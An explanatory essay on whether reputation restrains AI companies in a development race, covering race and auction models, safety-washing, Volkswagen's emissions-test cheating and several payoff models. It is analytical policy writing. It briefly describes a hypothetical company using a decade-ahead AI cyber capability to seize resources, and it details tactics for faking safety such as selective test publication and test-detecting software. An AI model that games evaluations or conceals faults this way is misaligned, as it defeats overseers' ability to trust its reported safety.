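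Models of this kind give conflicting results on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger, and that adding more makes the players less reckless. So we can't conclude from theory alone that an industry with fewer AI companies would be more careful. In this model, all the players choose the same level of risky activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If AI companies behave like this, reputation would have to restrain the company that cares about it least.

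### When safer technology invites more risk

Even if reputation persuades companies to pay for safety research, that research may not always make AI safer, according to the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model, attributes this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists who wear helmets, for example, may ride a little faster, though usually not enough to cancel out the protection. Companies in a race have an additional reason to offset safety gains by taking more risks, because their rivals can do the same.

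Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can build an AI system with a performance of 50 and a 10 percent risk of disaster, or one with a performance of 70 and a 20 percent risk. It chooses the weaker system. Researchers then discover a technique that halves both risks, and every company adopts it. If the company keeps building the weaker system, its risk falls to 5 percent. But it can now build the stronger system at the 10 percent risk it accepted before, and it may lose customers to a rival if it doesn't. If all the companies choose the stronger system, the technique improves performance but the risk stays at 10 percent.

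Companies don't trade extra safety for better performance if they are already at a performance boundary, where better performance is too expensive to be practical. They can only use the extra safety to be safer. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at that boundary, so small advances in safety may help most with reckless companies. Companies that already hold back somewhat, including those that are cautious only because they fear for their reputation, may use the advances to hold back less.

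According to Modeling Cooperation, large enough advances do improve safety, because they bring companies to the boundary. An advance can also help if only the leader gets it, or if it works for weaker systems but not for the strongest. In a rare case, an advance raises total risk, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice. It also says that harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation make risk compensation worse.

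In the model, as the group describes it, companies weigh performance against the risk of disaster, and no customers leave a company for taking too much risk. If customers did leave, companies might keep more of the extra safety. But customers would have to judge the risk that remains, and a company's published safety research shows only that it has become easier to be safe.

### Why customers may not restrain a racing company

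Leaving reputation out of these models would be a fair simplification if reputation has little effect on AI companies. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why market pressure may be weak in AI.

Buyers can't inspect a complex model, so they won't pay more for a safe one, and a careful company earns no premium that it would be afraid to lose. The company may not know how safe its system is either. Researchers can't try every possible input to a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, and they only partly understand how it reaches its decisions. An overconfident company may therefore spend too little on safety without meaning to, and the threat of a bad reputation won't deter it because it doesn't think it is taking a risk.

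Automated tests such as Petri have made models easier to compare since Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, but a test can only find the faults its designers thought to look for.

Harm to outsiders is harder to fix with better information. Some of it is so diffuse that no company seems responsible, as when AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less. Some of it may fall on future generations, who can't punish a company by canceling a subscription or refusing a job. Employees and officials can object on their behalf, but how much this restrains a company depends on how hard the objectors are to replace.

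Waiting to see what goes wrong works for products that fail often and do little damage, but it is a poor way to learn about a system that could cause irreversible harm the first time it fails, such as by taking down a power grid. Askell and colleagues expect irreversible failures to become more likely as AI becomes more capable and people rely on it for more things.

A bad reputation also can't cost a company more than its future premiums, which were worth $90 million in the earlier example of repeated sales. If an accident that does $100 million of damage is enough to drive every customer away, reputation gives the company no more reason to prevent one that does $100 billion. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about compensation, which can't exceed what a company is able to pay. Both pressures are therefore weakest, relative to the harm, in the worst accidents.

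Finally, a company might gain such a large lead that it no longer needs the market's approval. Some researchers think AI progress could be discontinuous, with one system suddenly years ahead of all others. Askell and colleagues imagine a company whose tools for cyberattack and defense are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. It could use them to seize resources or undermine its competitors, and their value would be "largely divorced from the process of getting market feedback." Very fast but steady progress could have a milder effect of the same kind, since courts and regulators might be too slow to respond.

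METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fits the milder version but is not evidence of a sudden jump. Askell and colleagues also think that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably still have some market incentive to be careful, though a weaker one. It would presumably still want to sell products, and people pay less for products they don't trust. So the argument from a sudden lead applies mainly to a system that leaves its owner with no need for customers, which nobody has built.

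### Whether the problem is the race or the outsiders

These reasons mix two explanations of why a race is dangerous. One is that companies don't bear the harm they do to outsiders. The other is that racing makes people take too much risk even when they would bear all of it themselves. An exchange about *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), an essay on how AI policy research can do good, separates the two. Allan Dafoe is one of the researchers behind the safety-performance tradeoff model. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and went on to direct work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

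In the essay, Dafoe argues that intense competition leads developers to cut corners on safety, and that it can erode anything else people value that gets in the way of performance, such as privacy and equality. A commenter objected that competition often has the opposite effect, since parents pay extra for safe baby products and car makers advertise how safe their cars are. The commenter added that people often give up privacy voluntarily for cheaper or better services. The commenter agreed that competition will probably make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe AI harms people who neither built nor bought it. If AGI threatened only its developers and their customers, the commenter wrote, "AI safety would not be a big problem."

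Another reader pointed out that car makers took decades to include seatbelts as standard. The commenter answered that buyers hadn't wanted them. When Ford offered seatbelts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its buyers took them. Even after the law required car makers to install belts, it took decades for most Americans to wear them. On this account, manufacturers left out a safety feature because competition led them to give customers what they wanted.

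Dafoe replied that the commenter was thinking of the safety of a customer choosing a product, while he himself meant the safety of the developer and perhaps of the world. He agreed that competition will encourage safety if it helps a company win. He was worried about residual safety, the part left over once a company has done everything that improves its performance.

He also argued that a race can waste safety even if only the competitors are at risk. His example was an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Suppose two people bid for a $100 prize. In equilibrium, each bids a random amount between $0 and $100, with an average of $50, so together they spend an average of $100, the full value of the prize. If they had tossed a coin instead, each would have been $50 better off on average. If the bids are risks to the bidders' own health instead of money, both take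 serious risks for a prize that one of them would have won anyway. The waste arises because whatever improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces the other's.

How much they waste depends on what Dafoe calls competitive pressure, which is how much an additional investment in winning improves a competitor's chances. The pressure is zero if luck decides the contest, or for a competitor so far ahead or behind that no effort would change the result. It can be very high when competitors are closely matched. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with unknown capabilities, the pressure is 1/µ, the amount by which each point of safety given up raises a team's chance of winning.

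The commenter's examples are good evidence that competition can make products safer when buyers value safety, and they show why the danger to outsiders deserves most of the attention. They don't rebut the auction argument, because car makers can sell safer cars without racing for a single prize. Dafoe's argument shows that a race can go wrong even without harm to outsiders, though he accepted that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse. His argument is little evidence of how much safety AI companies give up.

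The seatbelt story fits both positions, and it is discouraging for anyone who relies on reputation. The belts were cheap and visible, and they protected the buyer. If only 2 percent of buyers wanted them, a company's customers may care even less about a precaution they can't see that protects strangers. The figure is limited evidence, though, because declining to pay $27 for a belt is different from forgiving a manufacturer whose brakes fail, and a hospital or bank buying AI may be more careful than a family buying a car.

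Under Dafoe's definition, any precaution that wins a company customers or recruits helps it compete, so it isn't residual. Reputation with those groups therefore can't protect residual safety, but this is true by definition and doesn't tell us how much safety is neglected. That amount can also change. Seatbelts were once an extra that hardly anyone bought, and car makers now compete on safety. If business customers began to insist on independent audits before signing a contract, those audits would no longer be residual.

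## The case that reputation can be managed without caring about safety

Even if business customers insisted on audits, a company could sometimes produce evidence of safety without being safe. Its reputation depends on what other people believe about it. Amoral reputation management means valuing reputation only for the income it brings and protecting it in whatever way costs least. A company that does this will pay for safe conduct only when that is the cheapest way to earn trust.

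### Seeming safe and being safe

The argument goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill a king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anybody would do wrong with such a ring, and that people would praise a man who never used it to each other's faces but privately think him an idiot.

Glaucon then compares two men. One is completely unjust, but hides it so well that everyone trusts him and he grows rich. The other is just, but everyone believes he is a criminal and punishes him. If justice is worth having only for the reputation it brings, the unjust man has the better life. Plato has Glaucon state this view, which Glaucon doesn't hold, so that Socrates will refute it. Socrates answers that the just man is happier because his soul is in good order, an answer that is hard to apply to a company.

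Companies don't have magic rings, but they can do things with some of the same effect. A company's expected reputational loss from careless work is

chance of a failure × detection probability × loss if people find out.

A company's expected loss of trade from harming customers is the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that the harm is traced to the company, multiplied by the trade it loses if that happens. Halving any of these numbers saves the company the same amount, but only halving the first prevents any harm. A food stall, for example, could clean its kitchen, make a poisoning harder to trace, or build enough goodwill that diners forgive it. An owner who cares only about future trade picks whichever is cheapest.

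*The Pyramid of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Carroll, 1991) distinguishes three types of manager, which helps to place this owner. Moral managers want profit, but only within the law and sound ethical principles. Immoral managers actively oppose what is right and treat the law as an obstacle. Amoral managers do neither, some because they are careless and don't notice that their decisions hurt people, and others because they have decided that ethics belongs in private life, not business.

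One of Carroll's examples of moral management is McCullough, a chain saw maker that had put chain brakes on its own saws for years. It left its industry association because the association fought mandatory safety standards. Carroll's examples of amoral management include McDonald's, which packed food in polystyrene without thinking enough about the waste and switched to paper after people complained. So an amoral company can behave well once its customers object, as defenders of reputation would expect.

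Carroll counts an intent to deceive customers as immoral rather than amoral. Managing reputation amorally is therefore a motive that can lead to any kind of conduct. The same manager might pay for a safety test one year because it is cheap and hide a failed test the next. Carroll thought most amoral managers were the careless kind, but he gave examples rather than a count. *Models of Management Morality for the New Millennium* (Carroll, 2001) still offered only hypotheses about how common amorality is.

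### Cheaper ways to earn trust

A company can lower the detection probability by choosing which test results to publish, without making a false statement. Suppose a test catches an unsafe AI model half the time, at random. A company that runs the test once and publishes the result has a 50 percent chance of passing off an unsafe model as safe. If it runs the test four times and publishes only the best result, the chance is 94 percent. A suspicious customer could treat every missing result as a failure, but only if she knew which tests the company had run.

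Silencing staff also lowers the detection probability, because employees are the people most likely to report a skipped test before it hurts anyone. A company can use confidentiality agreements, make a departing employee's pay depend on silence, or punish people who complain openly enough to deter others. Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If 50 people know a secret, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting one year and about a 1 percent chance of lasting nine.

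A promise with no penalty for breaking it earns a company trust immediately, and hurts the company only if people notice that it broke the promise. If they do, the company looks dishonest as well as careless, and may lose more customers than if it had promised nothing. Vague wording removes most of this risk, because a promise to test models "appropriately" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 30 days.

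A company at fault for a failure can make people less likely to hold it responsible by blaming users or suppliers. This is easiest when several companies contributed to the product, as is common with AI. Such blame is sometimes fair, since people do misuse good products. But unfair blame can protect the company without convincing anyone, because customers who are unsure who was at fault have less reason to leave.

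Lobbying can lower the chance that shortcuts are detected across a whole industry by defeating rules that would make companies report accidents or open their records to inspectors. It can also weaken the legal minimum standard. Shapiro's result implies that reputation alone must then deter shortcuts that are more tempting, and it may fail. The chain saw association's campaign against mandatory standards was lobbying of this kind.

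Paying for visible safety work mostly limits the damage an accident does to a company's reputation. A company with a record of safety grants and published research may get the benefit of the doubt afterward. Even excellent work of this kind can be the wrong choice if the same money would have prevented more harm somewhere less visible. Carroll observes that some firms consider themselves socially responsible because they give to their communities, although he thinks philanthropy matters less than obeying the law and avoiding harm.

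Klein and Leffler treated conspicuous spending as collateral, which a company forfeits when customers learn it has cheated. If customers are unlikely to find out, the company earns their trust with the same spending and risks very little.

### When rewarding visible safety makes hidden safety worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewards for visible work can do harm even if nobody hides anything. If a school pays teachers according to their students' scores on a test of basic skills, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure. A fixed salary may be better, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

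One of their models concerns a builder who divides his time between finishing a house quickly, which the owner can measure, and attending to details, which she can't. He minds only the total amount of work, and he enjoys the job enough to put in some hours without extra pay. On a fixed wage, he doesn't care how he divides those hours, so he does as the owner asks. But even a tiny bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on details, so he spends no time on details. If a house built that way is worthless, the owner should offer no bonus.

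In less extreme cases, some reward for the measured work may be worthwhile. If the measurement is exact and nothing rewards the hidden work, the best reward for each extra unit of measured work is

R = V − k·H.

V is the value of one more unit of measured work, H is the value of one more unit of hidden work, and k is how much hidden work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of visible safety work is worth $3 million to the public and an extra month of hidden safety work $5 million. If a month of visible work displaces half a month of hidden work, the best reward for a month of visible work is only $500,000. If it displaces 0.8 of a month, the best reward is minus $1 million, so the public would do better to discourage visible work. But the two kinds of work may help each other. If a month of visible work leads to an extra half month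 of hidden work, the best reward rises to $5.5 million.

AI companies could be in any of these positions. Chips and safety researchers are scarce, so a team that spends a month preparing a public safety report has a month less for everything else. But a tool for studying what happens inside a model might help both with published tests and with problems that customers never hear about. Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers fits the idea that visible work displaces hidden work, but doesn't establish it.

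The comparison with a school is also imperfect, because nobody sets the reward a company gets for a good reputation. Customers can't all agree to be less impressed by a high safety score. It may be more useful to apply another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendations and give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second.

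*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends a similar division of labor for AI, though for a different reason. Companies already have strong incentives to do alignment work that makes their products more useful. Governments and foundations should therefore favor the work that most reduces large risks relative to how much it improves products.

### The charge of safety-washing

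Some critics of the AI industry accuse it of safety-washing, or presenting a firm or product as safer than its conduct warrants. They argue that concern about AI is enough to make companies and governments talk about safety but not do much about it, so they naturally respond with gestures that require little of them. These critics are especially suspicious of statements that put trust ahead of safety, because customers who trust a product will buy it whether or not it is safe.

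Critics make a similar complaint about the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, arguing that a company interested only in profit would publish one too. Unless a law says otherwise, the company that writes a framework also judges whether it has complied, and can change the text when it becomes inconvenient. Publishing a framework may persuade officials that they don't need a law, or give them a first draft written on the company's terms.

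If companies can manage their reputations without caring about safety, we can learn little from a published safety framework about whether a company is careful or pretending. An argument about incentives can't show that a particular company is safety-washing, because that requires comparing what the company says with what it does.

Guest and colleagues describe a "false sense of security problem", in which safety work misleads people without anybody intending it. Research that makes AI seem under control may lead officials or companies to skip precautions. Even an accurate test for one danger could have this effect if people assumed it covered all dangers.

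### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

For about seven years, Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars that it advertised as clean, while software hid how much they polluted. Its methods are known in unusual detail because it signed a statement of facts when it agreed to plead guilty to U.S. criminal charges in 2017.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* describes how Volkswagen cheated on U.S. emissions tests. In 2006, the company was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, would fully apply to 2007 models. Supervisors realized that the company couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so engineers working under them wrote software to cheat on the official test. In that test, regulators ran a car on rollers through a published driving pattern. When the software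 recognized the pattern, it kept the car's emissions within the limits. On the road, it made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed.

Some engineers objected and took their concerns to a supervisor in charge of engine development. In November 2006, the supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The supervisor left the post five months later, more than eight years before the public found out.

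Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated on emissions in cars with a larger engine by using less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using less fluid allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and let the cars go further between services. Buyers could see these benefits, but the cars made the air dirtier for everyone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of trade when customers reward only what they can observe.

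In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. When they explained this to two supervisors, each told them to destroy the document illustrating the problem. The engineers then improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it also check whether the steering wheel was turning, which it doesn't do when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added the new version to cars it had already sold, and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

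Researchers at West Virginia University, not customers, uncovered the problem when they measured the emissions of three cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that the two Volkswagens in the study had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The next month, staff gave a supervisor a presentation that included the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software.

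Volkswagen supervisors decided to keep hiding that the company's cars treated emissions differently during tests, while appearing to cooperate with regulators. For more than a year, employees gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that didn't reveal the cause. Regulators then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script for the next meeting that would have kept the secret, but on August 19, 2015, an employee ignored it and told California's regulator the truth. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the violation a month later. In November, Volkswagen still publicly denied that its larger engines had forbidden software, and Audi had to admit 17 days later that they did.

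Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties (U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*), on top of settlements worth $15.7 billion. The case covered about 590,000 cars in the United States. By 2024, fines, refits and legal expenses had cost the company more than €32 billion worldwide, according to Claims Journal (2024).

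Those costs are liability and repairs, not reputational loss. The evidence of lost trust in Volkswagen itself is weaker. Fortune (2020) reported that Volkswagen's brand had fallen from 18th to 25th in a ranking of the world's most valuable brands, and that the company had paid its American dealers $1.2 billion for their losses. A brand ranking is a rough guide to lost sales, and some of the brands that overtook Volkswagen may have risen for other reasons.

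The managers paid much less than the company did. A German court convicted four of them of fraud, sending two to prison and giving the others suspended sentences (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, denies responsibility. A settlement required him to pay €11.2 million (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO*), less than a two-thousandth of what the scandal cost the company. Germany's highest civil court has since ruled that the shareholders' approval of the deal may be void.

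*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that the scandal also lowered the value buyers placed on other German makers' cars by $2,057 on average and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. The paper compared the change in demand for these carmakers with the change for others, and also used estimates of what buyers were willing to pay.

In an earlier version of their study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart sold about 105,000 fewer cars in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. The main cause was damage to the carmakers' collective reputation, the trust that people place in a whole industry or group of firms. Some buyers also gave up on diesel, while others reduced the loss by choosing another German car over a Volkswagen.

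A dishonest AI company could likewise drive customers away from its honest rivals, which would give those rivals a reason to check on it. The size of the effect could be very different in AI, because German carmakers shared a national reputation for engineering, and AI companies may have no equivalent.

### When pretense costs more than safety

An obvious objection is that pretending was expensive for Volkswagen. Cicero wrote that "no pretense can be lasting", in one of several translations on the quotation site WIST. Hiding a problem can also make the punishment worse. Obstruction of justice raised Volkswagen's culpability score, which helps set the fine, from 8 to 11.

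However, we know about Volkswagen because its concealment failed. Companies that hid their problems successfully are missing from the known cases, which makes concealment look more dangerous than it is. Volkswagen's secret also lasted far longer than we would expect from the example of 50 independent employees. Engineers did object, but to their supervisors, and people who had helped build the software could expect to share the blame if they spoke up.

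Fear of exposure deters a company from hiding a problem if outsiders will probably find out, the company will still need their trust when they do, and the people who decide to hide it expect to be held responsible. The supervisor who approved the emissions cheating at Volkswagen left that post within months. A short safety race weakens deterrence further because outsiders have less time to discover what companies hide.

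A second reply is that honest conduct may be the easiest way to look honest. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates argues that the best way to win glory is to become as good as you want people to think you are. A bad flute player who wants to pass for a good one would find it simpler to practice than to buy fine clothes, travel with attendants, find a crowd to applaud him and avoid ever having to play.

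This is good advice about anything that customers test often. People use a coding assistant every day, so its developer would find it very hard to fake reliability for long. Precautions against a rare disaster may go untested for years, so faking them is easier. The advice also works only if a company can afford to follow it. Volkswagen's supervisors believed that an honest engine wouldn't attract enough American buyers, and software that cheated the emissions tests must have looked much cheaper.

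Outside audits make it harder for a company to fake safety, because it has to fool an expert with access to its records as well as its customers. Guest and colleagues recommend external auditors for AI systems but warn that important faults may be hard to detect. An audit is weak if the company knows exactly what it will involve. The EPA approved Volkswagen's cars using test results and assurances that the company itself supplied, and the company knew the driving pattern in advance. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they took their measurements on the road, where the software wasn't lowering emissions to pass a test. Volkswagen later had to agree to run its own road tests with the same type of equipment.

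Auditors also need to be independent of the company they check. As part of its guilty plea, Volkswagen accepted an outside monitor for up to three years. The company could propose candidates, but the U.S. Department of Justice chose the monitor. Volkswagen also agreed not to employ the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards, so a lenient report couldn't lead straight to a job.

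An AI auditor would need similar independence, and access to unpublished results and records of skipped tests. Even a good audit can draw effort away from hidden safety work, because a company that knows what the auditor will score can move its safety staff to that work. Auditors can discourage this by changing their tests without notice, but only for dangers that someone can measure.

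## How the conclusions change when a race model includes reputation

The race models described earlier leave out lost trust, and the theory of repeated sales leaves out rivals trying to finish first. Combining the two can show how much safety reputation adds in a race and what could undo that gain.

### Two firms with something to lose

Imagine two firms racing to build an AI system. (The model is an invented illustration, not a published one.) Each firm chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system works without an accident. Firm i beats firm j with probability

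1/2 + k(s_j − s_i),

which can't go below 0 or above 1. Equally safe firms have equal chances, and a firm that takes less care than its rival is more likely to win. The number k measures competitive pressure. With k = 2, a firm that cuts its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

The winner earns B if its system works. If the system causes an accident, the winner earns nothing from it, and there is a chance d that people trace the accident to the firm, which costs it L in future income. The loser of the race neither gains nor loses. Firm i's expected payoff is therefore

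[1/2 + k(s_j − s_i)] × [s_i·B − (1 − s_i)·d·L].

Suppose both firms have the same safety level, s, and one of them considers raising it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning falls by kε, which costs it kε × [s·B − (1 − s)·d·L]. But it still wins about half the time, and its system is then less likely to cause an accident that would cost it both the prize and its reputation. That is worth ε × (B + d·L)/2. The firms stop adjusting when the cost equals the benefit, which happens at

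s = 1/(2k) + d·L/(B + d·L),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Without reputation, the firms would choose 1/(2k). Reputation adds the rest.

The table shows the results for k = 2, a prize of 100, a reputational loss of 50 and a detection probability of 0.5, and then for changes to one feature at a time.

| Case | Safety level | Chance of an accident | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
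| No reputational loss | 0.25 | 75% | 12.5 |
| Loss of 50 for the firm at fault | 0.45 | 55% | 15.6 |
| The same loss, but a prize of 1,000 | 0.27 | 73% | 128.1 |
| Loss of 50 for both firms, whoever is at fault | 0.31 | 69% | −1.6 |
| Loss for the firm at fault, but both firms hide accidents | 0.30 | 70% | 10.1 |

Reputation nearly doubles the safety level and leaves the firms better off, even though they now have more to lose. Each firm would have been willing to take more care if its rival had done the same, and the threat of losing customers pushes both to do so.

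Raising the prize to 1,000 removes most of the gain. This supports the view that a large enough prize outweighs reputation, but only if the reputational loss stays at 50. If the prize is mostly future sales, a firm that loses its customers' trust may lose a similar share of the prize however large it is. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 500, the safety level is 0.45 again. So the ratio of the loss to the prize matters more in this model than the size of either, but the model doesn't settle the dispute over trillion-dollar valuations.

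Reputation leads to perfect safety only if d·L, the probability of detection times the loss, is at least (2k − 1)·B. When k = 2, that is three times the prize, so with a detection probability of 0.5, the loss would have to be at least six times the prize. Only a firm whose other business is worth far more than the race could lose that much.

A shared loss does much less for safety. If both firms pay after any accident, the equilibrium is

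s = (B + d·L)/(2k·B) = 0.31.

A firm still wants to avoid causing an accident itself, but it has less reason to let its rival win, because the rival's accidents would cost it money too. Both firms now expect to lose money by racing.

Finally, suppose each firm can pay 3 to reduce the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.1, for example by silencing staff or publishing only its best test results. At a safety level of 0.45, this cuts a firm's expected reputational loss from 6.9 to 1.4, which is worth more than the 3 it spends. Both firms do it, and since accidents are now less costly to them, their safety level falls to 0.30. Each ends up with 10.1 instead of 15.6. Yet a firm that stopped hiding its accidents while its rival continued would get at most 7.6. Racing firms may therefore have a selfish reason to want a disclosure rule that binds them all, even if none would disclose its accidents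 alone.

### Short races and long races

In the invented model, a race is a single decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, so firms can earn money before anyone wins the prize and customers have time to punish them.

In each round, two firms share revenue b in proportion to their speed. A safe firm pays a cost c, and an unsafe firm pays nothing and works u times as fast. With probability d, an unsafe firm's conduct comes to light and it earns nothing in that round. Han and colleagues call this a simple form of regulation. In a later paper based on the same model, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe it as customers refusing a product over safety concerns, which makes it a reputational loss. They give these average payoffs for a round:

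| Firm's choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − d)·b/(u + 1) + d·b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − d)·u·b/(u + 1) | (1 − d²)·b/2 |

A safe firm takes the whole market whenever its rival is found to be unsafe. When both firms are unsafe and only one is found out, the other can take the whole market.

The first firm to complete all the rounds also wins a large prize, which firms split if they finish together. But a firm that has been unsafe throughout may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. Han and colleagues simulate a population of firms that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

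Their usual values are b = 4, c = 1, u = 1.5 and a prize of 10,000. If the chance of a setback is 40 percent, the average payoffs per round, including the prize, are:

| Length of race | Detection probability | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 0 | 51.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 | 46.2 |
| 100 rounds | 0.5 | 51.0 | 90.7 | 1.8 | 45.9 |
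| 1 million rounds | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 million rounds | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the short race, a firm does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. Detection barely changes this, since an unsafe firm would still average 90 against a safe rival even if customers caught every unsafe firm in every round. In the long race, a detection probability of 0.5 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

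In a short race, firms as a group do better by being safe if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/u, which is 33 percent here. But they choose safety only if that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3u), or 78 percent. Neither threshold depends on the detection probability.

This result supports critics of reputation less than it might seem, because the model lets an unsafe firm keep the prize however often customers catch it. Being caught costs the firm one round's revenue, and customers will buy from it again in the next round. If AI customers have longer memories, or if the prize itself depends on their trust, reputation could matter in a short race too. The result is most convincing for a prize that customers can't withhold, such as a decisive military advantage.

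In a long race, reputation can make firms more careful than is best for their own payoffs. With a setback risk of 20 percent and a detection probability of 0.5, both firms choose safety and earn an average payoff of 1.0, although they would average 1.2 if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to encourage risk in long races. But they measure welfare by the firms' average payoff, so their conclusion doesn't justify risking other people's lives.

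Cimpeanu and colleagues vary which firms compete with each other. When a few firms have many competitors and most have only a few, unsafe development becomes less common in both short and long races, because well-connected firms influence many others. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top and suggests that officials could achieve a lot by influencing a handful of companies. But firms in the simulations copy successful strategies, so a well-connected firm that prospered through unsafe development would spread it just as effectively.

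### Private losses and shared catastrophes

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) shows that the difference between private and shared losses also matters for the decision to deploy AGI.

Tan considers two rivals who are each deciding whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D, including the one that held back. The expected payoffs are

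leader: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower: −(1 − π)·D.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, as in the earlier example of firms racing at an expected loss, so leading is better whenever the prize exceeds I/π.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 billion. A rival will deploy first for a prize of $12.5 billion, far less than the $37.5 billion it would need to break even. Someone who counted both rivals' losses would deploy only for a prize of at least $62.5 billion.

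Now add a private loss, P, which only the rival that deployed an unsafe system has to pay. It doesn't cancel, and the prize needed to justify deployment rises to

[I + (1 − π)·P]/π.

A private loss of $50 billion doubles the required prize, from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. A loss of $200 billion raises it to $62.5 billion, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two rivals together. The $200 billion follows Tan's "double liability rule", which sets the private loss at 2D. The 2 is the number of rivals, so with five rivals the loss would be 5D. Counting harm to everyone outside the race would raise it further.

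Tan intends the penalty P to represent legal liability, not reputation. A rival would have to post collateral before deployment and would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than the formula, where P applies only when the system is unsafe. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but any private loss makes rivals more patient, and the rule could work for severe accidents that society survives.

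A reputational loss can play the same role as P, but not after a catastrophe that leaves no customers. If an accident makes people distrust every AI company equally, the reputational loss becomes another shared loss and cancels out too, so reputation restrains the leader only to the extent that customers distinguish the company at fault from the others.

Tan also argues that a warning shot, a serious accident short of a global catastrophe, won't slow the race by itself. The rivals may decide that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on their decision. A warning shot may even make them hurry. In the example, a rival who thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the other's only 70 percent, would deploy even for no prize, to stop the other from going first. On this account, a warning shot helps only if it leads to private penalties or to an agreement to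 share the prize.

That conclusion depends on what people learn from the accident. If the rivals decide their own systems are less safe than they had assumed, π falls, and Tan's formula implies that they will wait. Lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the required prize to $25 billion. Customers, insurers and officials may also react more strongly to the next accident, which would raise P. So the argument gives reason to doubt that fear of a shared disaster will restrain the race, but an accident could still do so by making companies doubt their own products or expect harsher treatment.

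### How large the loss should be

A bigger penalty isn't always better, because a company that fears accidents too much may hold back a product that would do more good than harm. Choi and colleagues work out the right size for a company with no competitors. Measure everything in units of the company's profit from a safe product. If customers gain C on top of that profit, and an unsafe product does total harm D, the company's own loss from an accident should be

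L = D/(1 + C).

For example, suppose a safe system earns its developer $100 million and gives customers another $300 million in benefits, while an unsafe one does $2 billion of harm. The developer keeps a quarter of the benefits, so it should bear a quarter of the harm, or $500 million. It will then release the system if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in six, which is also when release does more good than harm on average. If the developer expected to lose only $200 million, it would accept a risk of up to one in three, and if it expected to lose the full $2 billion, it would accept at most one in 21.

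Choi and colleagues call L liability, but a reputational loss affects the developer's decision in the same way. If the developer already expects to lose $200 million in future sales, legal liability only needs to add $300 million.

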